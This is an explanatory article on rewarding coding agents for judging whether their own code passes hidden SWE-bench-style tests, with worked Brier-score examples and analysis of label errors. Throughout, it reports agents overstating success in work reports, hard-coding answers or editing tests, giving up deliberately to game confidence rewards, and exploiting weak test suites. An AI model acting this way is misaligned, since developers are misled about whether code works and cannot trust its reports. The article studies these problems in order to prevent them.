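# Hidden test suites as ground truth for rewarding a model's assessment of its own code

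## How can hidden tests be used to reward a model for judging its own code?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a software project. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from automated tests, which are short programs that run the new code and check what it does. Developers can also use these tests to score the model's assessment of its own code. If the model estimates how likely its solution is to work before the tests run, the training procedure can compare that estimate with the result and reward accuracy.

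Developers want good estimates because they increasingly read an agent's closing report and little else. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In one of these cases, a user asked the agent to repair a database with missing tables. The agent added some calls and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because every database command began with a comment and the agent's routine discarded commands that did.

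Ordinary training does little to discourage this. If the reward depends only on whether the code passes, a failed solution gets no reward, whether the model honestly reports the failure or confidently claims success. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that reasoning models in general have the same problem, because a reward for correctness alone gives a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded answer. A reward for self-assessment gives the model credit for reporting that its solution fails.

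OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a proof of concept for a related idea, training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. OpenAI argues on its alignment blog that an honest admission is easier to produce and to check than a solution to the original task. That seems right for deliberate shortcuts, where the model can point to what it did. Confessions help less with bugs the model never noticed, which an outside check has to find.

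### How a SWE-bench task is built

The usual outside check follows a method that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark drawn from the public history of 12 Python projects on GitHub. Users there report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Good pull requests tend to include new tests for the bug they fix, and the method depends on these tests.

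Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. This left 11,407 candidates. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after the programmer's fix, and dropped any candidate that would not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. The final benchmark has 2,294 tasks.

Each task consists of the issue text, the repository as it stood just before the fix, and the pull request, split into a gold patch and a test patch. The gold patch is the human-written change that resolved the issue, and the test patch contains the changes to the test files. Fail-to-pass tests in those files fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check for the requested behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass both before and after, so they check that the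 change has not broken something else. The median task has a repository of nearly 1,900 files, a gold patch that changes about 15 lines, one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a simple example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, whose kernS function crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The issue shows the crash, and the fail-to-pass test calls kernS on the same input and checks that the result equals the intended expression.

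The method has spread beyond the original benchmark. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists later benchmarks in the same family, including SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened, and SWE-bench Pro. The family now covers other languages, images in bug reports and longer tasks. Developers also build training tasks this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that turn mined repository changes into tasks, with a check that each task's tests fail before the reference change and pass after it.

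### Why the tests are hidden, and why one failure is enough

The model receives the issue and the old repository, but not the test patch. It can still run the repository's existing tests, which may include earlier versions of some regression tests, and it can write its own.

Hiding the tests helps prevent cheating on the coding task. A model that can read a test can hard-code the expected answer for that input, or it can edit the test. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reviews several benchmarks in which coding agents did both. Secrecy matters even more for self-assessment, because a model with access to the grading tests could run them and copy the result into its confidence statement. Training would then reward the copying, which doesn't help a developer whose project has no such tests.

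A submission passes only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. Jimenez and colleagues treat a missing test as a failure, and they give a patch that cannot be applied a score of zero. This strictness is useful because it rejects patches that fix the issue but fail a regression test, which they label "Breaking Resolved". A developer who merged one would fix a known bug but introduce another without knowing it.

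*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the all-tests reward as a standard recipe for software agents, but points out that it gives no credit in training for partly correct patches. Rewarding the share of tests passed would give partial credit, but it would also give high scores to useless patches when most of the tests are regression tests. With one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests, an empty patch passes 51 of 52, or 98%. *CodeLift* therefore gives more weight to tests that fewer patches pass. For self-assessment, a pass-or-fail result is still convenient because a probability has to refer to a definite event.

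### From a submission to a score

Write c for the model's stated confidence, the probability it gives for its own solution being right, and z for the label, which is 1 if the submission passes the hidden test suite and 0 if it fails. One attempt then goes like this:

1. The model reads the issue, explores the repository, edits the code and submits a patch.
2. It states c. The number has to be fixed before the hidden tests run.
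3. A separate program runs the hidden suite on the patched repository and records z.
4. The program computes a score from c and z, and the training procedure uses it to update the model.

In the training setup of *Li²SAO* (2026), the grader starts a fresh container (an isolated copy of the computing environment), resets the repository, applies the patch and restores the protected test files before running the tests, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with those files. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) instead runs the hidden tests in the same container where the agent worked. Both papers use z only to reward the code, and neither has the model report c. To collect c, a training program needs a fixed format. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) has the agent write a whole number from 0 to 100 between two tags, counts a missing or garbled number as 50%, and adds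 a small reward for correct formatting.

For the score itself, Hathidara uses a formula based on the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting:

self-assessment reward = 1 − (c − z)²

The reward is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. Because the formula squares the error, small errors barely lower the reward, while large ones bring it close to 0.

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and the model's function sorts the list and returns the element in the middle. It correctly returns 2 for [1, 2, 3], but it returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], where the median is 2.5. Suppose also that the model notices the problem with even-length lists but submits the function anyway, and that the hidden suite includes a test on [1, 2, 3, 4]. The test fails, so z = 0. The model earns 1 − 0.10² = 0.99 if it stated a 10% chance of passing,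 but only 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 if it stated 95% for the same code. Nearly all of the reward therefore depends on whether the model's stated probability reflects the problem it noticed.

| Stated confidence | Reward if the suite passes the code | Reward if the suite fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | 0.0975 |

The square does more than punish large errors. Let p be the probability that the submission passes, given everything the model can work out about it. (Once the code exists the outcome is already settled, as Damani and colleagues note, so p describes the limits of the model's knowledge.) The average reward for stating c is then

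1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it vanishes when c = p, so the model earns the highest average reward by stating its true probability of passing. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many simple formulas lack it. If the reward were 1 minus the plain distance between c and z, a model with a 70% chance of passing would average 0.58 by stating 70% and 0.70 by stating 100%, so training would push it towards certainty. Under the Brier reward, the same model averages 0.79 by stating 70% and 0.70 by stating 100%.

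### Adding a reward for solving the task

If the self-assessment reward is used alone, a model can earn the full reward of 1 every time by submitting an empty patch and stating a 0% chance of passing. A model that makes an honest attempt with an even chance of passing can average at most 0.75. Training on this reward alone could plausibly produce a model that fails on purpose and correctly predicts that it will fail.

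The remedy is to add the task reward, which is simply z:

combined reward = z + 1 − (c − z)²

Damani and colleagues omit the constant 1 from this formula, which doesn't change which behaviour scores best. They prove that stating the true probability of success maximises the expected reward for any given answer, and that among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. When c = p, the average combined reward is 1 + p², which rises with p. An empty patch with 0% confidence now earns 1, the attempt with an even chance averages 1.25, and a solution certain to pass earns 2. In the median example, stating 10% confidence in the buggy code still earns 0.99, but fixing the bug and stating 95% earns 1.9975.

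Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, is also proper, but its penalties are unbounded. When it is added to the task reward, an honestly rated attempt with an even chance of passing averages about −0.19, while a certain failure honestly declared gets 0, so the model can again gain by failing on purpose. Damani and colleagues show that their result extends to scoring rules with suitably bounded penalties.

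### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be good or bad in two ways, and a single score can hide which one is at fault.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the submissions to which it gives 80% confidence succeed. The common measure is expected calibration error, which groups statements into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual success rate in each bin, weighted by bin size. A lower error means better calibration. Discrimination is how well stated confidence ranks right solutions above wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

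Suppose a model solves 30% of its tasks. If it always states 30% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which patches to check. If it states 90% on every success and 80% on every failure, its discrimination is perfect, but a developer who trusted those numbers would merge a lot of broken code. The Brier reward penalizes both faults, averaging 0.79 in the first case and about 0.55 in the second, compared with 1 for a model that states 100% on every success and 0% on every failure.

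Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measure discrimination and calibration separately for agents judging patches from their own underlying model. They found these agents heavily overconfident on SWE-bench Pro. They also describe using good estimates to accept high-confidence patches automatically and send the rest to a human reviewer, which requires discrimination to sort the patches and calibration to set the cutoff.

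### Experiments that come close

Several experiments train models on parts of this loop, and the parts do not yet add up to a test of the whole.

Hathidara uses the exact reward formula with a multi-step agent, but on household simulations, text games and online shopping rather than code. In live training on the household tasks, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without hurting task success. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was going to fail, but it had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. This matters for code because a model may know that medians are tricky without knowing that its own median function is broken. Hathidara also compared six scoring formulas on the shopping task, including the improper plain-distance one, and found no clear difference in AUROC. This is limited evidence against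 needing a proper rule, because AUROC measures only ranking, and an improper rule can make calibration much worse without changing the ranking.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on self-contained programming problems. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of contest-style problems, the combined reward of Damani and colleagues cut expected calibration error from 0.393 to 0.231 compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but accuracy also fell, from 32.0% to 26.7%. The proof about the combined reward describes the best possible behaviour and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a conflict between accuracy and calibration in an overconfident model, where a training step that improves one tends to worsen the other. Their own method applies the task reward only to the text of the solution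 and a separate confidence reward only to the confidence statement. It reached 31.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.223. On a question-answering task, Damani and colleagues had seen almost no loss of accuracy with the combined reward (62.1% against 63.0%), while calibration error dropped from 0.37 to 0.03. How much accuracy the combined reward loses therefore probably depends a good deal on the task and the setup.

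*SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) is the closest work in its use of tests. Its model reads the full record of another agent's attempt at a repository task and answers yes or no to whether the attempt succeeded. It earns +1 if its answer matches the unit test results and −1 if it does not. Before training, the model said yes to nearly everything and recognised only 51 of 14,704 failed attempts. After imitation training followed by reinforcement learning, it recognised 64% of them, and its overall accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. A model can evidently learn to spot failure from test results. But a yes-or-no reward is the same whether the model is 51% or 99% sure, and judging another agent's patch may be easier or harder than judging one's own.

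### Passing visible tests, passing hidden tests, and working

People easily confuse the claims that a piece of code passes the tests the model could see, that it will pass the hidden tests, and that it does what the task asks.

When an agent reports success, it often means that its code passed the visible tests, which can be very weak evidence that the code is correct. In the example of the median function, a model that tested its code only on [1, 2, 3] and [5, 7, 9] would have seen every test pass. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* describes a worse case, in which the tests passed only because the agent had created a replacement for the component it was supposed to set up.

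The label z records whether the hidden tests pass. The code's true correctness, y, is 1 if the code does what the task asks and 0 if it does not. Researchers routinely use z in place of y. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), for instance, compares models' ratings of their own patches with "ground-truth correctness", which it determines by running the official SWE-bench suite. This substitution does no harm in the median example, where the suite is sound and z and y are both 0. But a test suite is a finite list of checks that a programmer wrote with one particular fix in mind, so it can pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

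A false pass (z = 1, y = 0) is a pass given to code that does not do what the task requires. It happens when no test covers the broken behaviour, or when the tests are easy to game, which OpenAI asked its reviewers to watch for. A false fail (z = 0, y = 1) is a fail given to code that does do what the task requires. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that use type hints. The hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that names its function anything else fails before any check runs. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tests that depend on newly invented names, but neither their filter nor the human reviewers of SWE-bench Verified removed this task.

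OpenAI says that perfect tests would ignore unimportant implementation details and resist shortcuts. Tests that reject code over such details produce false fails, and tests that accept shortcuts produce false passes. The formula 1 − (c − z)² depends on the suite's verdict, z, but not on whether the code is actually correct, y. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting the probability that the code will pass the suite, even when that differs from the probability that the code is correct.

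## What does a model learn to report when some test results are wrong?

The earlier median function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] instead of 2.5. If the hidden suite had no even-length test, this code would get a false pass because none of the remaining tests triggers the bug. A model that noticed the bug and stated a 10% chance of success would then earn 1 − (0.10 − 1)² = 0.19, whereas stating 95% would earn it 0.9975.

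The honest report earned far more with the even-length test in place, so removing that one test reversed the incentive. The task reward does not correct this, because it adds 1 in both cases. It also gives the model no reason to fix the bug. With 95% confidence, the broken function earns a combined 1.9975, the same as a repaired one would.

A false fail instead rewards a model for doubting working code. If a working solution to the Pylint task fails the tests because of a function name, a model that rightly gave it a 95% chance of being correct earns 0.0975, while one that wrongly gave it 10% earns 0.99.

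Single attempts like these have little effect because training averages over a great many. What the model learns to report depends on which report earns the highest average reward when some labels are wrong.

### How label errors move the best report

The previous section used p for the chance that a submission passes. That equals the chance that the code is correct only if every label is right. From here on, p is the model's belief that its code is correct, and q is the chance that the code passes the hidden suite.

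Code can pass in two ways. It can be correct and avoid a false fail, which has probability p(1 − b), or it can be incorrect and get a false pass, which has probability (1 − p)a. Adding the two gives

q = a + (1 − a − b)p

Since the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the best report is c = q, or

c = a + (1 − a − b)p

Take error rates of a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, which are chosen only for illustration.

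| Belief that the code is correct | Report with the highest average reward | Average reward for stating the belief | Average reward for the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 0.774 | 0.803 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.750 | 0.753 |
| 95% | 86.5% | 0.876 | 0.883 |

The model learns to overstate the chance that doubtful code is correct and to understate it for code that is almost certainly correct. The two errors cancel when the true chance is a/(a + b), here about 67%. The model's reports should all end up between a and 1 − b, which is 20% to 90% at these rates, so a developer who automatically merged only patches rated 95% or higher would merge none.

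The penalty for honesty is small here, at most 0.029 in the table, because the errors affect only some submissions. Such a weak incentive might take a long time to change a model's behaviour, but more training data will not remove it. More data lets the model estimate q more precisely, and its reports will look perfectly calibrated when someone checks them against the same faulty labels.

All of this also applies outside reinforcement learning. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the same formula for classifiers that learn from mislabelled examples. The formula would apply to the method in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), which trains a small classifier on a coding agent's internal activations to predict whether the agent will succeed. The paper uses coding tasks because unit tests offer "objective, deterministic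 ground-truth verification". If some of those tests are wrong, the classifier will learn to predict whether the agent passes the tests instead of whether it succeeds.

### Error rates count submissions, not flawed tasks

The share of tasks with weak tests, which audits often report, can be far from a. The suite without the even-length test is flawed, but it still gives the right label to every median function that works and to every one that fails on [1, 2, 3]. If 30 of 100 tasks have a gap like this, incorrect submissions come equally from all 100 tasks, and a third of the incorrect submissions to the flawed tasks pass because of the gap, then a is 10%.

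*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, cites an attack that deliberately searched for known-incorrect patches that would pass, and found one for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. This figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary model's incorrect patches pass.

The rate a also differs from the share of passing submissions that are broken, which depends on how good the model is. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, about 5% of passing submissions are broken for a model that truly solves 80% of its tasks. With the same suites and error rates, the share is 67% for a model that solves 10%, because it submits far more incorrect code.

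### Why task rewards cope better with the same errors

Researchers have studied label errors mostly for task rewards, and there the news is better. With error rates a and b, correct code earns an average task reward of 1 − b and incorrect code earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect suite and 0 for one whose results are unrelated to correctness. If J is negative, incorrect code passes more often than correct code.

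In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether such errors only slow learning or change its outcome. They analyse GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Subtracting the average removes a, which raises every attempt's expected reward equally, and leaves the difference between correct and incorrect code, multiplied by J. In their model, the share of incorrect answers shrinks towards zero when J is positive, stays constant when J is 0, and grows when J is negative. Experiments on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards reproduced the boundary at J = 0. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also finds that training on code can tolerate a fair amount of noise, though other experiments, described later, are less reassuring.

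None of this applies to calibration. Suppose a model can submit either of two solutions, one with a 90% chance of being correct and one with a 30% chance. Under perfect labels, their average task rewards are 0.90 and 0.30. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, they become 0.83 and 0.41. The gap is smaller, but the first solution still earns more, and a task reward only needs to preserve that order. A confidence report needs to match the actual chance of being correct, but here the highest-scoring reports are 83% and 41% instead of 90% and 30%. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant a from the task reward, but it cannot fix the self-assessment reward, where a changes which report scores best.

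With the combined reward and constant error rates, the average reward for the best report is 1 + q², and q rises with p as long as J is positive. The model therefore still does best by submitting the code most likely to be correct, but it has to misstate that probability to do so.

### Errors that a model can learn to predict

So far, a and b have been constants, as if the suite gave wrong results at random. The errors of real suites are more systematic. For example, a suite with no even-length test will miss the same bug every time it occurs. These persistent errors are the main reason to be cautious about the tolerance results, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* states that its controlled experiments do not model them.

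Menon and colleagues show that the formula still holds if a and b vary from case to case. Under the weakened suite, a is 1 for this bug in the median function. If correct code always passes (b = 0), the best report is then 100%, however sure the model is that its code is broken.

A model cannot read the hidden tests, but it may be able to guess what they check. In the SymPy example, the fail-to-pass test used the input quoted in the issue. After enough tasks, a model could learn that code that handles the issue's example usually passes, even if it breaks on other inputs. This is an inference from the incentives, and none of the studies covered here measured it directly.

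The incentive is easy to calculate, though. Suppose half of a model's incorrect submissions fail on the example in the issue and never pass the tests, while the other half fail only on other inputs and pass 40% of the time. The average false-pass rate is then 20%. If the model can detect that its code is broken but can't distinguish the two kinds of bug, it does best to state 20%, and its average reward is 0.84. If it can distinguish them, it should state 0% for the first kind and 40% for the second, which raises its average reward to 0.88. The extra reward comes entirely from predicting what the tests miss, which doesn't help a developer judge whether the code works, since all of these submissions are broken.

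Real false passes do seem to cluster in a small share of tasks. In the training set that *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined, repairing the worst 18 of 250 task suites would remove about half of the rewarded false passes. The suites were informative on average (J above 0), but an average like this describes hardly any individual task. A model that learns which kinds of task have weak suites can do better than one that applies the average to every task.

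Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage from a faulty task reward depends less on how often errors occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce outputs that trigger them. If the model rarely produces such outputs, training has little to reinforce. Self-assessment is probably easier to corrupt, because the model only has to recognise, in code it would have written anyway, a bug that tests tend to miss. An error that does little harm in a task reward could therefore still distort the model's confidence. Little theory exists to settle this, as Gupta and Joshi point out that the analysis by Rad and colleagues has no counterpart yet for errors that depend on the response.

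Persistent errors are also harder to undo. If a and b were known to be 0.2 and 0.1 for every submission, a reader could recover the model's belief from its report c as (c − a)/(1 − a − b), turning 27% back into 10%. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, build a correction for known error rates into the score itself, as a later section explains. But when the rates vary, the same report can correspond to different beliefs. A report of 40% corresponds to a belief of about 29% at the rates above, and to certainty that the code is broken where a = 0.4.

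### When the ranking survives

A developer who only wants to decide which patches to review first needs good discrimination and can do without calibration.

When the error rates are constant and J is positive, the best report still rises with the model's belief, so patches the model considers more likely to be correct get higher numbers. Those numbers are closer together than they would be without test errors, so small fluctuations in the model's reports can more easily change the order.

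It can break when the rates vary. Compare two patches:

- The first is the buggy median function, which the model gives a 5% chance of being correct. The model also expects the tests to miss this bug 85% of the time and never to fail correct code. The best report is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 86%.
- The second is a careful Pylint patch with a 90% chance of being correct. Incorrect patches for this task never pass, but 30% of correct ones fail because they use a different function name. The best report is 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%.

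A developer who reviewed only the lower-rated patch would be checking the one that probably works and would merge the other, which probably doesn't, without review. Both tasks have a positive J, so a positive J alone does not prevent this mistake.

Menon and colleagues identify conditions under which the order is preserved. Roughly, label errors must be most common where the truth is most uncertain and become rarer towards both extremes. A technical condition also limits how the difference between the two error rates changes. They consider this reasonable for human annotators, who tend to mislabel hard cases. It fits test suites less well, because a missing test lets plainly broken code pass, so errors can be frequent where the model has the least doubt. The order is more likely to hold among several attempts at one task than among patches for different tasks, provided that the attempts'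 bugs are about equally likely to escape the tests.

Label errors affect cutoffs more easily than rankings. For the simple case where correct and incorrect code have the same error rate f, Menon and colleagues show that a cutoff t on the true probability corresponds to a cutoff of t + f(1 − 2t) on the distorted probability. A developer who wants patches with at least a 90% chance of working would set the cutoff at 90% if the suite is sound, but at 82% if 10% of labels are wrong. Only a 50% cutoff stays the same. When a and b differ, even the 50% cutoff usually changes, as the middle row of the table shows.

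### What the guarantees of the combined reward assume

Damani and colleagues call their combined reward RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. Their proof that it favours both accuracy and calibration shows what can go wrong even with perfect labels, and where the labels enter the argument.

Give the Brier term a weight k, so that the reward is

z − k(c − z)²

If the labels are always right, z and y are the same. A solution with probability p of being correct, honestly reported, then earns on average

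p − kp(1 − p)

The model has an incentive to write better code only if this average never falls as p rises. Its slope, 1 − k + 2kp, is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k, so the weight k must not exceed 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest value that meets this condition.

With k = 2, an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success earns −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The model therefore does better by giving up, as it does on every task where its chance of success is below 50%.

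Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. They work out when a reward rules it out, for any pair of smooth formulas f(c) for correct answers and g(c) for incorrect ones. There are three conditions:

1. f′(c)/(c − 1) must equal g′(c)/c at every confidence level. This balances the two formulas so that the honest report sits at the point where small changes bring no gain.
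2. That shared ratio must never be positive. More confidence then never lowers the reward for a correct answer and never raises it for an incorrect one.
3. As confidence approaches 0, a correct answer must earn at least as much as an incorrect one.

For the weighted Brier reward, the ratio is −2k at every confidence level, so the first two conditions hold. At zero confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − k and an incorrect one earns 0, so the third condition again requires k to be at most 1.

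Tan and colleagues saw this problem when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and question answering. When the Brier score was the only reward, with none for correctness, accuracy dropped to nearly zero on all four datasets. With k = 2, the effect varied by dataset. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy on the easiest group fell from 53% under an ordinary correctness reward to zero. On a set of questions with some of the source passages removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, so the model seemed to be giving up selectively on the hard ones. Accuracy on BigMath, another maths set, barely changed. Some of the trained model's answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With k = 1, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

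The condition on k is therefore worth taking seriously, but like RLCR's guarantee, it assumes that the labels record true correctness. Damani and colleagues count an answer as correct if it matches the reference answer. They found that errors in checking maths answers could destabilise training, so they restricted their maths data to problems with numerical answers, which a program can verify almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues assume that the evaluator is deterministic, and list evaluation noise as a limitation because it may affect the confidence estimates. For code, a deterministic evaluator is not enough, because the suite without the even-length test gives the same wrong result for the buggy function every time.

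*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls z in the RLCR reward the "correctness label", but with a hidden suite, z records only whether the code passes. Both guarantees still hold if "passes the suite" replaces "correct" throughout. A model does best by submitting the code most likely to pass and stating that code's chance of passing. With k at most 1, it gains nothing by failing the tests on purpose.

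A model may still get a higher reward by submitting code it has identified as broken. Suppose it has a working patch with a 60% chance of passing, because the tests may require names that the issue never mentions. It could instead hard-code the expected result for the input quoted in the issue, which has a 90% chance of passing. Under the combined reward, the working patch averages 1 + 0.60² = 1.36 and the hard-coded one 1 + 0.90² = 1.81. Persistent errors can therefore make the reward favour the wrong code as well as the wrong confidence, whereas constant error rates with a positive J would never reverse the order of the two patches.

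### Training may overshoot the best report

These calculations identify the report with the highest average reward. Whether a model learns to give that report depends on the training algorithm, and one common algorithm can push the model's reports well past it.

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this method on events that are random from the model's point of view, using a logarithmic score. On synthetic data, the model gave the highest available probability to events with a true chance above 50% and the lowest to those below it, and expected calibration error was 0.24. Without the division, the error was 0.002. A language model that predicted the results of gene experiments showed the same pattern, with an error of 0.29 with the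 division and 0.04 without it.

The division causes trouble because the standard deviation depends on the outcome. When a model's reports cluster at high confidence, its scores vary more after a fail than after a pass, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty for a fail more than the reward for a pass. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes and derive the probability that training then pushes reports toward. If scores vary twice as much after a fail as after a pass, a model with a 55% chance of passing is trained to report about 71%. They also show that with more than two outcomes the distortion may flatten the probabilities instead of sharpening them.

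Label errors could make this worse. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a model that gives its code a 45% chance of being correct should give it a 51.5% chance of passing. The errors raise the figure above 50%, and an algorithm that exaggerates in the way Bereket and Leskovec observed would then push the report towards certainty. The comparison is loose, because in both studies all the reports in a group are scored against the same outcome, while coding attempts at one task contain different code and get their own labels. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues avoided the issue by leaving out the division, which seems a sensible default when training confidence on test results.

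### Is it enough to call the number a test forecast?

One could defend the model's reports as accurate predictions of whether its code will pass the hidden tests. If everyone reads "95%" as "95% likely to pass the hidden tests", nobody is misled.

For some purposes, predicting the test result is the right goal. *ANTE* (2026) trains coding agents to predict the outcome of a check, and the agent earns full credit for confidently predicting a failure that then occurs. The specific check actually runs, so the reward measures the accuracy of exactly what the agent forecast. A forecast of hidden-test results is similarly useful to someone deciding whether to pay to run a slow suite, or someone who wants to know how a model will score on a benchmark.

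A question that states what the reward measures also removes some of the pressure to mislead. If the model is asked for the probability that the code "works" but the reward depends on passing the tests, a model that has detected the even-length bug must either accept a score of 0.19 or claim that the code probably works. If it is asked for the probability of passing, it can truthfully answer 95% and note in its written report that the function fails on lists of even length. Developers who train on hidden tests should probably word the question this way.

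This training doesn't produce a self-assessment, though. The model earns no reward for the sentence about even-length lists, so training gives it no reason to look for such bugs or mention them. The number is also hard to use outside training. A developer requesting a new feature usually has no hidden test suite, so "95% likely to pass" roughly means that the code would probably pass the sort of tests used in training. To turn that into a probability that the code works, the developer would have to know a and b for this task and this kind of bug. Someone about to merge the median function wants to know whether it returns the median, but a model can correctly report a 95% chance of passing the tests while knowing that the function is wrong.

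## How often do hidden tests pass code that does not work?

Few studies measure *a*, the chance that incorrect code passes. Most collect patches that already passed and count how many are wrong, while others count tasks with weak tests. Using either count as an estimate of *a* can produce a figure more than ten times too high.

### Why tests from a pull request miss bugs

A programmer who adds a test to a pull request usually wants to confirm that their own fix works. They know how that fix works and have little reason to test for mistakes that someone else might make in a different fix. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a fail-to-pass result shows only that the test distinguishes the old code from the gold patch. A model's patch is a third version, and it can contain a bug that the other two lack.

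Telling two versions of the code apart is much easier than sorting a whole pool of patches into correct and incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues cite SWEPatchTest, a benchmark for model-written tests. The best configuration's tests failed on the old code and passed on the gold patch for 59.29% of tasks, but they also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every incorrect one for only 9.21%. Human-written tests may do better, but SWEPatchTest can't show this because its labels come from the official suites.

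SWE-bench's grading program runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so it can miss a patch that breaks something covered by other test files. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes an agent's patch for Django, a framework for building websites, that was supposed to make Django encode session data in an older format under one setting. The patch passed the hidden suite but failed a test in a file that the grading program did not run, apparently because Django's existing decoder could not read the new encoder's output.

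A test can also run a faulty line without checking its result. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses the term "coverage gap" for code that no test runs, and "semantic blind spot" for superficially correct behaviour that passes a test.

### The same problem in automatic program repair

Software researchers found false passes long before language models wrote patches. Early automatic repair tools tried one edit after another until a buggy program passed its tests. Wang and colleagues cite a manual check of 84 passing patches for Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, which found that only 11 were correct. In another study they cite, most of the passing patches amounted to deleting the relevant functionality. Researchers call such patches overfitted, because they fit the tests rather than the requirement. Wu and colleagues cite a study that also found overfitting in patches by novice programmers.

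The early tools could run the grading tests without limit, so in effect they searched for gaps in the tests. Hiding the tests prevents that search within a single attempt, but reinforcement learning partly restores it across attempts, because training reinforces any behavior that passes the hidden tests, even if it produces broken code.

EvalPlus (2023) showed that the problem also affects language models. It expanded the tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, about 80-fold, and the larger suites caught wrong solutions that the originals had passed. According to Wu and colleagues, the expanded suites use inputs that a model generates or a program mutates from existing ones. Written preconditions filter out invalid inputs, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. This method works well for a small function that takes an input and returns an output. In a repository,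 someone first has to work out which of nearly 2,000 files to test, and what database or other packages the test needs.

### Retesting patches that passed

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) automated that step. GPT-4o reads the issue, the original test patch and an outline of the repository, and picks the files most likely to need new tests. It then narrows its choice to particular functions and lines and writes the tests. This costs about $1.60 per task. Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on the gold patch and on leaderboard patches that had passed the original suite. Where the results differed, two of the researchers reviewed the tests and patches by hand.

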